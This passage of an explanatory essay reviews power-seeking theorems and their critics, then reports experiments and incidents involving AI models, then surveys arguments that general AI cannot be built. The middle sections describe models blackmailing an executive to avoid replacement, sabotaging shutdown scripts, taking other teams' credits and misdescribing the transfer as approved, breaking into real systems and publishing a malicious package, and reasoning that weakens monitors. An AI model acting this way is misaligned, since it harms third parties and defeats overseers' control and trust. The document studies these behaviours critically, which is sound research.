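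Seeking power isn't always optimal, however. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which one route leads to three endings and a shorter route leads to two of them. When rewards are uniformly distributed, the longer route has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but the shorter one is optimal two-thirds of the time. The longer route is worth taking only when the best ending is the one the shorter route can't reach.

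POWER can also overstate an agent's abilities. Anyone buying a lottery ticket could choose the winning one, but we wouldn't say they have the power to win. Turner and colleagues suggest a variant that counts only what an agent can achieve with the policies it knows about.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" notes that its theorems apply to finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, and to optimal policies, which trained systems rarely reach. It only conjectures that agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense, and it gives no formal account of when one agent's pursuit of power leaves others with less.

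### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. It requires only that the agent is retargetable, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. The settings can be a reward function or any other input that affects the agent's decisions.

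They also prove a stronger majority. The first theorem guaranteed only that at least as many arrangements favour the room as favour shutdown. But each arrangement that favours shutdown can be turned into one that favours the room in three ways, by swapping shutdown's reward with that of any of the three tasks, and no two of these swaps produce the same arrangement. So the arrangements that favour the room outnumber those that favour shutdown by at least three to one. In general, if $n$ such swaps are available, the majority is at least $n$ to one.

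The theorem doesn't require agents to be clever or to want anything. One of Turner and Tadepalli's example agents takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and lets Pac-Man die only if the number is 1. Another picks an ending at random. A robot that did this with our four endings would go into the room three times in four, just as often as the optimal robot. So an agent can "tend to seek power" in the theorem's sense without wanting power. The theorem doesn't apply to a program that always chooses death, whatever its settings.

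Turner and Tadepalli's main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. Suppose the trainers reward an agent for the items it holds at the end, and it can find a key in the first room or a sword a few rooms away. If a capable agent stays in the first room, the key must be worth more to it, so swapping the values of the key and the sword will make it leave. DQN, an older learning algorithm, can't be retargeted this way because it never finds its way out of the first room, whatever the reward. Go-Explore, which explores much better, can probably be retargeted.

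Turner and Tadepalli speculate from this that as training methods improve, they will become more retargetable and so more likely to produce agents that seek power. People want general-purpose systems because they can direct them to many different tasks, so retargetability is hard to avoid.

The result also depends on whether the options counted are first moves or later outcomes. If the player in *Montezuma's Revenge* will die unless it climbs down a ladder, four of its five possible first moves are fatal. If the agent's settings assign values to first moves, most settings will kill it. If they assign values to later outcomes, most settings will send it down the ladder, because almost all the outcomes require it to be alive. Turner and Tadepalli consider the second kind of agent more useful and more worrying.

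### Thorstad's three objections

Thorstad examined several of these theorems in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and a later paper concentrates on the one from Turner and colleagues. Thorstad first objects that this theorem supports the wrong step of the risk argument. The argument depends on the claim that agents would pursue their goals in catastrophic ways, but the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, which matters mainly at a later step, in answering the reply that people could switch such an agent off. POWER is also useful to an agent with a harmless goal, such as saving the whales. Even an agent that wants to keep its options open might not want to overthrow humanity, since it would then have fewer other agents to interact with.

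This is right about the argument for catastrophe. Still, a machine that resists shutdown would be a serious problem even if its goals were only moderately faulty, because switching it off is one of the main ways to correct it.

Thorstad's second objection is that the threat would be easy to remove. He replaces the shutdown state with a region called Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can never leave, but it can move freely among many harmless states in which it does things like counting sheep. Suppose Dreamland has six outcomes and the room still has three. The best of the nine outcomes is then in Dreamland for two thirds of reward functions, so most of them lead the robot to go there.

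Turner and colleagues could accept this result, but then designers could solve the problem by building a Dreamland. Alternatively, Turner and colleagues could reply that a sophisticated agent would see no important difference between counting sheep in one state and in another. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but points out that accepting it means giving up the method of counting states. If six harmless states may be no more attractive than one, we can't conclude much from shutdown being a single state either.

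The result depends heavily on which differences affect the robot's reward. If how it counts sheep makes no difference, the six dream outcomes all have the same reward, and the room is best three times in four again. If which of the three tasks it does makes no difference either, the room is best only half the time. We can't learn from the theorem which differences would matter to a real machine. If its goal were to make paperclips, what happened outside Dreamland would probably matter a great deal, and what happened inside wouldn't matter at all. So Dreamland is a good objection to counting states, but it doesn't show that a machine with a goal in the outside world would accept being shut down.

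The third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to rearrange these values, 18 give a crime the highest value, the same majority that favoured the room over shutdown. That doesn't mean he was likely to become a criminal, because people don't get their values by shuffling numbers. To predict how agents will behave, we need to know which values their training could easily have given them, and the model leaves out training.

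This is the most serious of the three objections, and Turner and colleagues partly anticipated it. They noted that some arrangements might be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Thorstad goes further and expects a superintelligence to conclude that eliminating itself would be better than disempowering humanity. This argument works only if training gives the machine a motive to act on that conclusion, which Carlsmith doubts.

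### Gallow's weak biases

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are random, and still finds little instrumental convergence. He imagines an agent called Sia whose desires assign a number to every way the world could be. Each world's number has the same expected value, is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it, and is independent of the numbers for other worlds. Under these assumptions, if Sia faces a single choice between any two options, she is equally likely to prefer either one.

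This is consistent with the robot example, because the robot gets to choose again after it enters the room. If a lottery assigned it one of the three tasks instead, the room would be worth the average of the three rewards, which under Gallow's assumptions would be higher than the reward for shutdown only half the time. The room's whole advantage therefore comes from the later choice, and Gallow does find that random desires make an agent somewhat more likely to pick options that offer more choices later.

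He finds that Sia is also biased towards keeping its present desires, as Bostrom expected, and towards options that leave less to chance. An option that could lead to many different worlds mixes good ones with bad ones, so its expected value is usually close to the average and less often the highest among the options. In Gallow's illustration with three options, Sia picks them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%, while an unbiased choice would give each a third.

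Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence or more resources. Pursuing some of these may even leave more to chance. If an agent is likely to disrupt the world, it may be harder to predict what will happen if it survives than if it doesn't, and an agent that makes itself smarter can't be sure what it will choose afterwards. Having more options isn't the same as having power in the ordinary sense, and it can have drawbacks, since many options take time to consider and having them may make others resentful.

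Gallow concludes that these biases support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. But the bias towards later choices can be strong in some decisions. If the room offered 99 tasks instead of three, the best ending would be in the room 99 times in 100. How often a real machine would face such a decision is an empirical question, and Gallow says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions an agent might face.

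### Tarsney's decision trees

Tarsney thinks that there is some truth in instrumental convergence, but that the earlier theorems assume too much about agents' goals and situations. He uses a decision tree instead of an endless series of rewards. The agent follows branches until it reaches a final outcome, choosing at some forks while chance decides at the others. Each plan gives the agent a certain probability of reaching each outcome. Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery, and he measures power by which lotteries the agent can choose from.

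His "random agent" maximises expected utility, but we know almost nothing about its preferences. Its utilities could come from any probability distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no set of utilities, and assigns zero probability to complete indifference. He distinguishes three strengths of convergence for a choice between two options. Power is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful option as the other. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful option, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

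The strength of convergence depends on what makes one option more powerful than another.

| What the more powerful option offers | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other option offers, and some others | Strict |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to improve on each in every direction | Absolute |
| The same as the first row, but only after swapping some outcomes | Weak |
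| The same as the second row, but only after swapping some outcomes | Strict |

In the second row, the agent always chooses power because, whatever it wants, it can shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. It would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get the more powerful option. Money or computing power might provide this kind of power if they helped with every goal, although Tarsney admits that this is an idealisation.

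Survival fits the first row, and usually the second. If an agent is destroyed, it has only one lottery left, over what happens without it. If it survives, it can get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, or choose a different one. Free information also never reduces an agent's power, since the agent can ignore it. But most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so options rarely fit the first two rows exactly.

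Tarsney then proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of options and predict what a random agent is likely to choose. The proof works for three or more outcomes, and an example with four shows the idea. With the first option, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. With the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

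An "easy to please" agent gives three outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth a utility of 0. It prefers the first option, which guarantees it a utility of 1 by letting it avoid the bad outcome, while the second gives it only 5/6. A "hard to please" agent gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0. It prefers the second option, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. Whether a random agent is more likely to choose the first or the second therefore depends on whether most agents are easy or hard to please. Assuming that goals are random doesn't determine which kind is more common, so any ranking of the two options would sometimes lead to the wrong prediction.

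Tarsney's result is more informative about agents that could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both agents would then get a utility of 1, the most any option could give them. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Suppose an agent could choose any outcome and make it 97% likely, leaving a 1% chance for each of the others. The easy-to-please agent would get a utility of 0.99 and the hard-to-please one 0.97. Compared with its favourite limited option, the first would lose only 0.01, while the second would gain 0.47.

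Convergence is therefore more useful for predicting the behavior of a superintelligence with a good chance of taking over the world than that of one AI among many powerful rivals. Tarsney adds that an agent might still decline absolute power if seeking it meant giving up a great deal, or if it expected to do very well without it. This fits Carlsmith's view that an easy path to power makes a takeover much more tempting.

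Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals. One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. In his example, friends ordering pizza are so deferential that they would all accept whatever any one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents that want different things and won't defer to one another are more likely to compete for power.

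### Counting goals and training them

Turner has since become a critic of this approach. In the essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024), he calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and lists both of his papers on power-seeking as examples. He says he misdirected thousands of hours to proving such theorems because he believed that reinforcement learning produces agents that try to maximise reward. He argues that in modern methods the reward controls how strongly each experience changes the network, and that the network needn't learn to pursue reward. Turner and Tadepalli had already made a similar point in a footnote to their 2022 paper.

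The essay mainly criticizes a related argument that training will probably produce a "schemer", an AI that behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. According to this argument, many different goals could lead an AI to scheme, while only a few specific goals would make it behave well for its own reasons. Turner quotes a reply by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who show that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything general.

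Neural networks often learn the general rule even though many other rules fit their training examples. Suppose a network trains on 90 of the 100 possible single-digit sums, and each answer can be any number from 0 to 18. There are $19^{10}$, or about six trillion, ways to answer the remaining ten sums, and only one gets all ten right. If training picked at random among all the rules that fit the 90 examples, the network would almost certainly get some of the remaining sums wrong. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment with four-digit addition in which networks succeeded on sums they hadn't seen, although almost every rule that fit their training examples would have failed.

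The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger agreed that counting rules this way is invalid, but said he had always counted something else, such as the parameter settings of a network that would produce each kind of behaviour. Counting these settings is better because training adjusts the parameters, and many different settings can produce the same behaviour. Turner answers that nobody understands neural networks well enough to do this count, and reports that Hubinger agrees.

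The comparison with addition shows that we can't predict the result of training by counting possibilities. Scheming or power-seeking could be likely anyway, because training might favour them for other reasons, and Turner doesn't claim otherwise. He still thinks the theorems are informative about the goals an agent uses in its own planning, though not about which policies are optimal for a reward function.

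Turner's essay also excludes systems that developers deliberately train to act on their own. He still worries that people will turn AI into agents and give them large projects, that competition will push companies to automate their decisions, and that governments will misuse AI. One reader asked about training an AI for a very long time on varied tasks until it learned to pursue particular outcomes in many circumstances. Turner replied that this could be a very bad idea, because training for agency might well produce it and the resulting goals might be broad. However, he didn't think catastrophe would follow by default.

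## What experiments and incidents show about AI systems' goals

No theorem tells us which goals training produces, so researchers have tested language models directly. They put a model in a position to protect itself, gain resources or exceed its instructions, and watch what it does. The action alone rarely settles what the model was aiming at. If an agent disables a script that is about to shut it down, there are at least four possible explanations:

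- Survival is one of its aims. It should then resist even when it has no task left to finish, and even against a clear order.
- It is pursuing an assigned task too hard. It should then accept shutdown once the task is done.
- It is playing a role, because the situation looks like a story or a puzzle. It should then behave differently in an ordinary setting.
- It is confused about what its instructions require. Clearer instructions should then end the resistance.

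Excessive pursuit of a task wouldn't count against instrumental convergence. Russell's robot disables its off switch only because it has coffee to fetch.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

*Agentic Misalignment*, published by Anthropic in 2025, tested 16 leading models as office agents in fictional companies. In one scenario, the model read emails showing that an executive was about to replace it with another system and was having an affair. The models that blackmailed the executive most often did so at rates of 79% to 96%, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the harmful behaviour came from "deliberate strategic reasoning", not confusion. Anthropic added that it knew of no such case in real use at the time.

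The best evidence that models aim to survive came from a version of the experiment in which the model had no explicit goal and was told that its replacement would share its priorities. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others doubted that the replacement would share their priorities or made up a rule that allowed them to protect themselves. The researchers thought the blackmail probably came from a mixture of a desire to survive, bad reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

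In a later experiment by Gomez, which *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* also describes, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 used sensitive information to put pressure on people even though nothing threatened the models or their goals. This makes survival a less complete explanation. Role-play could explain both results, because a secret affair, a deadline and a threatened employee are typical of blackmail stories, and language models are trained on many stories. The behaviour could still do harm, since an agent that acts out a blackmail story with a real email account sends real threats. But if the models are role-playing, the rates are a poor guide to what they would do in an ordinary office.

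### The shutdown script

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler test in 2025. A model worked through a series of easy maths problems and, partway through, learned that asking for the next one would run a script that shut it down. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, the journal version of the study, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the script so that they could finish. The wording and position of the instruction to allow shutdown made a large difference. Oddly, models obeyed it less often in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than in the user's message.

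Researchers at Google DeepMind then built a similar test and varied the instructions, with 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro for each version.

| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and shutdown means that a newer model replaces it for good | 100% |
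| To shut down only after it has handed in its answers | 100% |

The 7% figure overstates the resistance, because the researchers counted any action other than asking for the next problem as a failure to comply, even an attempt to save finished work. The last two rows are the most informative, because a model that valued its survival for its own sake should have resisted most when it faced permanent replacement, and should still have resisted when its work was done. Gemini did neither. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied every time under the clearer instructions. In many of the runs where Gemini failed to comply, it wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

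This is good evidence that unclear priorities and excessive pursuit of the task caused most of the resistance in this test. It doesn't rule out a weak preference for survival that a clear instruction overrides. Palisade's own clearer instructions reduced the sabotage but didn't end it, and the DeepMind researchers confirmed that those instructions worked less well than theirs. An aim that one sentence can override is much easier to control than a lasting one, but someone has to foresee the conflict and include that sentence in the instructions.

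*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems may resist shutdown in some situations, but suggests that the results for twelve of Palisade's thirteen models could mostly be evidence against widespread resistance. It also questions whether resistance during a maths exercise implies resistance that would lead to an existential catastrophe. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to avoid the problem of conflicting instructions by looking for inconsistent decisions. For example, if a model recommended replacing an older system but opposed its own replacement on the same facts, unclear instructions would be a poor explanation.

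### Lessons from ape language

In the 1970s, several groups of researchers tried to find out whether apes could learn a human language. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute compare that work with research on AI "scheming", the secret and strategic pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend. They argue that the ape researchers were too quick to credit the animals with human traits, relied too much on anecdotes, and had no strong theory of what they were testing, and that AI researchers should avoid these faults.

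The blackmail study is open to the first two criticisms. A model's remark that self-preservation is critical doesn't show how the model would have acted if the story had been different. DeepMind's shutdown experiment was better designed, because each rival explanation predicted a different result. Summerfield and colleagues' criticism of the methods, though, gives no reason to think that models can't have such aims.

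### Does reinforcement learning make it worse?

He and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called InstrumentalEval to study whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It has 76 tasks covering six kinds of behaviour, including evading shutdown, running copies of oneself and hiding unwanted actions. Another language model judges whether each answer shows that behaviour. The benchmark therefore measures what a model writes about a scenario rather than what it does, and some of the prompts almost invite a bad answer. In one, an AI organising a climate conference has to explain how it would handle influential sceptics, including any steps that people might not notice.

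Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models differ in so many other ways. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) instead ran the benchmark on 16 saved versions of one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, from successive stages of its training. The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems.

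| Stage of training | Answers showing instrumental behaviour |
|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning which of two answers people prefer | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

Most of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 may be partly noise, since each task is worth 1.3 percentage points and a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at that step. The later fall is better supported, because the two judges agreed on 88% of the final version's answers and the rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%. But Alparslan and colleagues cut off every response at 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so a model that had learned to reason longer might have been cut off before it stated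 a plan.

Even if the fall is real, it is little evidence about the kind of training that worries people most. A model trained on maths problems is rewarded for correct answers whether or not it has money or copies of itself. Both would be much more useful to an agent trained to run a simulated business for a year.

### Shortcuts in ordinary work

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to avoid dramatic scenarios by giving ten models seven routine computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a team is short of credits, and the agent has to keep the team's cloud service from slowing down. It can ask for an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the approval that company policy requires. The prompt doesn't mention the shortcut, so the agent has to find it among the files and tools.

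The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. Some shortcuts involved disabling shutdown controls or taking resources, but others were simply useful, so the 5.1% isn't a rate of self-preservation.

Each task had eight versions, which varied one condition at a time. When the official procedure worked and the rules forbade the shortcut, models used the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the official procedure could not succeed, they used it in 37 of 210. Telling them that success was critical made no difference. When the rules permitted the shortcut, making it useless for the task lowered its use by 7.6 percentage points. The models were therefore responding to what would complete the task, as instrumental reasoning predicts.

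The records of the runs fit models pursuing a task too hard better than models trying to survive. In 83 of the 86 cases, the model took a shortcut aimed at completing the assigned job, and in 74 of those it had tried the official procedure first. Confusion about the rules is a weaker explanation, since in 69 cases the model had already opened the relevant policy or another document that set out the limits. When the official route was blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and noted that the finance department would sort it out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

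Some models also misdescribed their actions. Gemini Flash, for example, called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved". Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't treat such statements as proof of deliberate deception, and they found no coherent long-term plan against the users. Only 11 runs showed clear signs that a model suspected it was being tested, although a model may suspect this without writing it down.

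### Wrong goals or a hot mess?

The argument for catastrophe requires more than a bad action. The system has to keep pursuing the wrong goal over many steps. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether models' failures look like that, or like the inconsistent behaviour of somebody who is a "hot mess". They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided its errors into two parts:

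$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Hägele and colleagues measured error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always answers 3 has a squared error of 9, all from bias, so its error-incoherence is zero. A model that alternates between −3 and 3 has the same squared error, but all of it comes from variance, so its error-incoherence is 100%. For multiple-choice questions and computer code, the researchers adapted the formula to answers that aren't numbers.

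Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This could have been because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more incoherent but about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but tended to be less coherent on the hardest. The researchers infer that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

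The measure can mislead because it is variance as a proportion of total error. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. A model can also seem less coherent after both its bias and its variance have fallen. If its squared bias falls from 9 to 0.1 and its variance falls from 1 to 0.9, its total error drops from 10 to 1, but its error-incoherence rises from 10% to 90%.

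Variation doesn't always mean incoherence, either. A diner who orders fish one day and pasta the next may like both equally. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) counts a model as incoherent only to the extent that its separate answers to a question contradict each other, and uses questions on which indifference is unlikely. Leading models did well on this measure, but it is designed to avoid wrongly labelling models incoherent, so a good score can't prove coherence. Models that researchers had deliberately made to behave badly through narrow extra training contradicted themselves a great deal. This is a problem for studies that use such models as stand-ins for an AI with a settled hostile aim.

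Hägele and colleagues mostly used tasks with agreed right answers, and they believe the models' training rewarded roughly the right thing. They accept that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error could come to dominate as models improve. The paper is therefore better evidence about how models fail at hard exams than about what a badly trained agent would aim at.

### Models that broke into real systems

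In 2026 the evidence began to include real incidents as well as experiments. That July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. In September it added a fourth incident and a long assessment of the models' behaviour. The models had to find a hidden piece of information on a practice target. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it open, and nothing specified which systems they were allowed to attack. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

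In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. To do so it needed an email account, which required a phone number, so it looked for money to pay for one. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Its search for money is the resource-seeking that Omohundro described, here for an exercise with a definite end.

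Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet around it was simulated, and in July Anthropic considered the incidents mainly operational failures. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the model said it believed. When investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in about 1% of its steps.

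The investigators also edited the record and reran the model from the edited point. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention the possibility, but no more likely to stop. An explicit statement that it had reached the public internet always stopped it from publishing the package by the original route. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier. Simple confusion doesn't explain these results well. Anthropic describes the faults as recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

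The other incidents differed in how much the models understood. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the organisers had included it in the exercise. In re-runs, it acted against the company 69% of the time. This rate fell to 23% when a notice on the system prohibited access, and to zero when the operator prohibited it.

Two models were willing to give up their tasks. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke its own practice target and tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for quitting didn't work. An unreleased research model had also lost its target. When investigators re-ran it from that point with a permitted way to quit, it always quit within four turns. An agent with an open-ended goal, or one that wanted to keep running, would have had little reason to quit. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempts to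 hide evidence and no coordination between models. Anthropic was assessing its own products, and has given METR, an independent evaluator, access for a separate investigation.

Training probably explains part of the difference between models. Anthropic tried training a version of Mythos 5 on impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. It released a version trained without those tasks, partly because users were likely to find that version more helpful, and now considers the decision a mistake. In a later comparison, a version with more of this training averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Whether a model persists past the point of harm therefore seems to depend partly on whether training ever rewards it for stopping.

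Anthropic's simulation of the incident gives a rough idea of how common the behaviour is. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These figures are hard to apply to normal use because the program running the simulation was meant to provoke bad behaviour. In the runs where the two newer models did harm, they had also written, correctly, that the situation was fake.

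### From 48% to zero

Models have also overreached outside misconfigured tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access. OpenAI had disclosed in July that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment.

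OpenAI then built a test based on its incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. A model gets a difficult or impossible cybersecurity task, and the testers record whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, while Astra did so in 0%. Astra is better at cybersecurity than Sol, so greater ability doesn't necessarily lead to more overreach. The test measures excessive pursuit of a task, not whether a model wants to survive.

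A model with a small failure rate could also score zero. If the testers had made 100 attempts, for example, a model that overreached 3% of the time would have had about a 5% chance of scoring zero. And OpenAI wrote this test after it knew what had gone wrong, whereas Anthropic had not anticipated its incidents in its checks before release.

OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in tests where the models were told to evade monitoring. Investigators rely on that reasoning to tell confusion from recklessness, and it can mislead them even when a model isn't trying to hide anything. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident when it had access to the model's reasoning, which included claims that everything was simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed.

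## Arguments that general intelligence cannot be built or learned

The argument about power-seeking matters most if people can build machines with the full range of human abilities. Some philosophers and scientists think that nobody ever will, or that training a machine on data could not give it those abilities.

### The argument from physics

The usual case for possibility starts from the brain and has three premises:

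- The brain is a physical system, and its activity produces intelligent behaviour.
- Given enough time and memory, a computer can simulate any physical system as accurately as anyone likes.
- An accurate enough simulation of a brain, connected to a body or a keyboard, would behave as intelligently as the brain.

If all three are true, a computer could in principle match human intelligence. Its builders wouldn't necessarily have to copy a brain. Birds show that heavier-than-air flight is possible, and aeroplanes achieve it without feathers. The argument leaves open whether anyone could afford the computer or find the right program.

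The premise about simulation goes beyond the Church–Turing thesis, which dates from the 1930s and holds that a simple idealised computer can do any calculation a person could do by following fixed rules. That thesis doesn't cover simulating physical systems. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, trace the physical version to David Deutsch, who proposed in 1985 that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. An ordinary computer can't do this for quantum systems, so Deutsch described a quantum computer that could.

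Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts sceptics' arguments about language models by what each sceptic denies. Some deny that any computer could produce language as people do, or that it could do so in a reasonable time. Others think a suitable program may exist, but that a model couldn't learn it from a feasible amount of data or that the model's design couldn't represent it. A few hold that using language isn't computation.

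A program can exist without anyone being able to find it. Mathematicians proved in 1989 that a very simple kind of neural network, if large enough, can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, but point out that the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the right parameters. Similarly, a library of every possible 500-page book would include a description of a cure for every curable disease, but its readers would have no way of telling which book was right.

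### Gödel, the Chinese Room and unwritten rules

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose reject the premise that a computer can simulate everything a brain does. They rely on a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Gödel showed that for any consistent set of axioms and mechanical rules that covers basic arithmetic, one can construct a statement that is true exactly when the rules can't prove it. A proof of the statement would lead to a contradiction, so the rules can't prove it, and the statement is therefore true. Lucas argued in 1961 that a person can see that the statement is true, while a machine that follows the rules can't prove it, so no machine is equal to a human mind. Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and suggested that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate.

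The main reply is that the statement is true only if the system is consistent. A machine can itself prove that the statement is true if its own rules are consistent. To do better, Lucas would have to know that the rules describing his own reasoning are consistent, and people often hold contradictory beliefs without noticing. Even if Penrose is right, the argument rules out only certain machines. Guerzhoy notes that Penrose allows thinking to be some kind of computation that ordinary computers don't do, so a machine that used the same physics as the brain might still think.

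John Searle's Chinese Room argument, from 1980, is about whether a computer can understand, not how well it can perform. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book written in English. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he produces answers by following the rules for matching the characters by shape. Readers can't tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing the man lacks, so running a program isn't enough for understanding.

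Many critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and still not understand Chinese. But Searle assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker, so his example gives no reason to doubt that a machine could do everything a person does. It is an argument against AGI only if AGI has to understand what it is doing.

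Searle also remarked that a simulated storm doesn't leave anyone wet. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, holds that a simulation of a process that handles information, by contrast, can be the real thing. A simulated calculator that adds two and two really does add them. Searle and his critics disagree about whether simulated understanding would likewise be real understanding.

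In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus argued against an assumption behind most AI research at the time, that skill consists of rules programmers could write down. An experienced driver, for example, brakes by feel. A list of rules for braking would need more rules about when to ignore them, and those would have exceptions too. The main reply is that modern neural networks learn from examples, and can recognise cats even though nobody has managed to write down what a cat looks like. Dreyfus was largely right about hand-written rules, but his argument doesn't exclude machines that learn.

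Landgrebe and Smith make a related argument against learning machines. They say that practical intelligence works below the level of consciousness, and that suitable training data for it could never be available. This is a serious difficulty for a machine that learns only from recordings of what people do, but a smaller one for a robot that learns by practising. A child learns to ride a bicycle this way, without data on anyone else's sense of balance.

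### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and Smith, a philosopher, set out their main argument in the 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They are strict materialists, so they agree that the brain is physical. But they argue that no one can ever get the equations and measurements needed to compute its behaviour, though they don't claim that the computation would be impossible if someone had them.

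Computers run algorithms, and algorithms carry out mathematical models. Landgrebe and Smith infer that a computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only if somebody has an adequate model of the system. Even a very complicated mechanical clock can be modelled adequately, because it has fixed parts that obey known laws. Landgrebe and Smith distinguish such complicated systems from complex ones, such as an animal or the weather, which take in energy from outside, change over time and depend on their surroundings. Simon's (2023) *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* lists seven such features from the book, including chaos, which means that tiny differences at the start can lead to large ones later.

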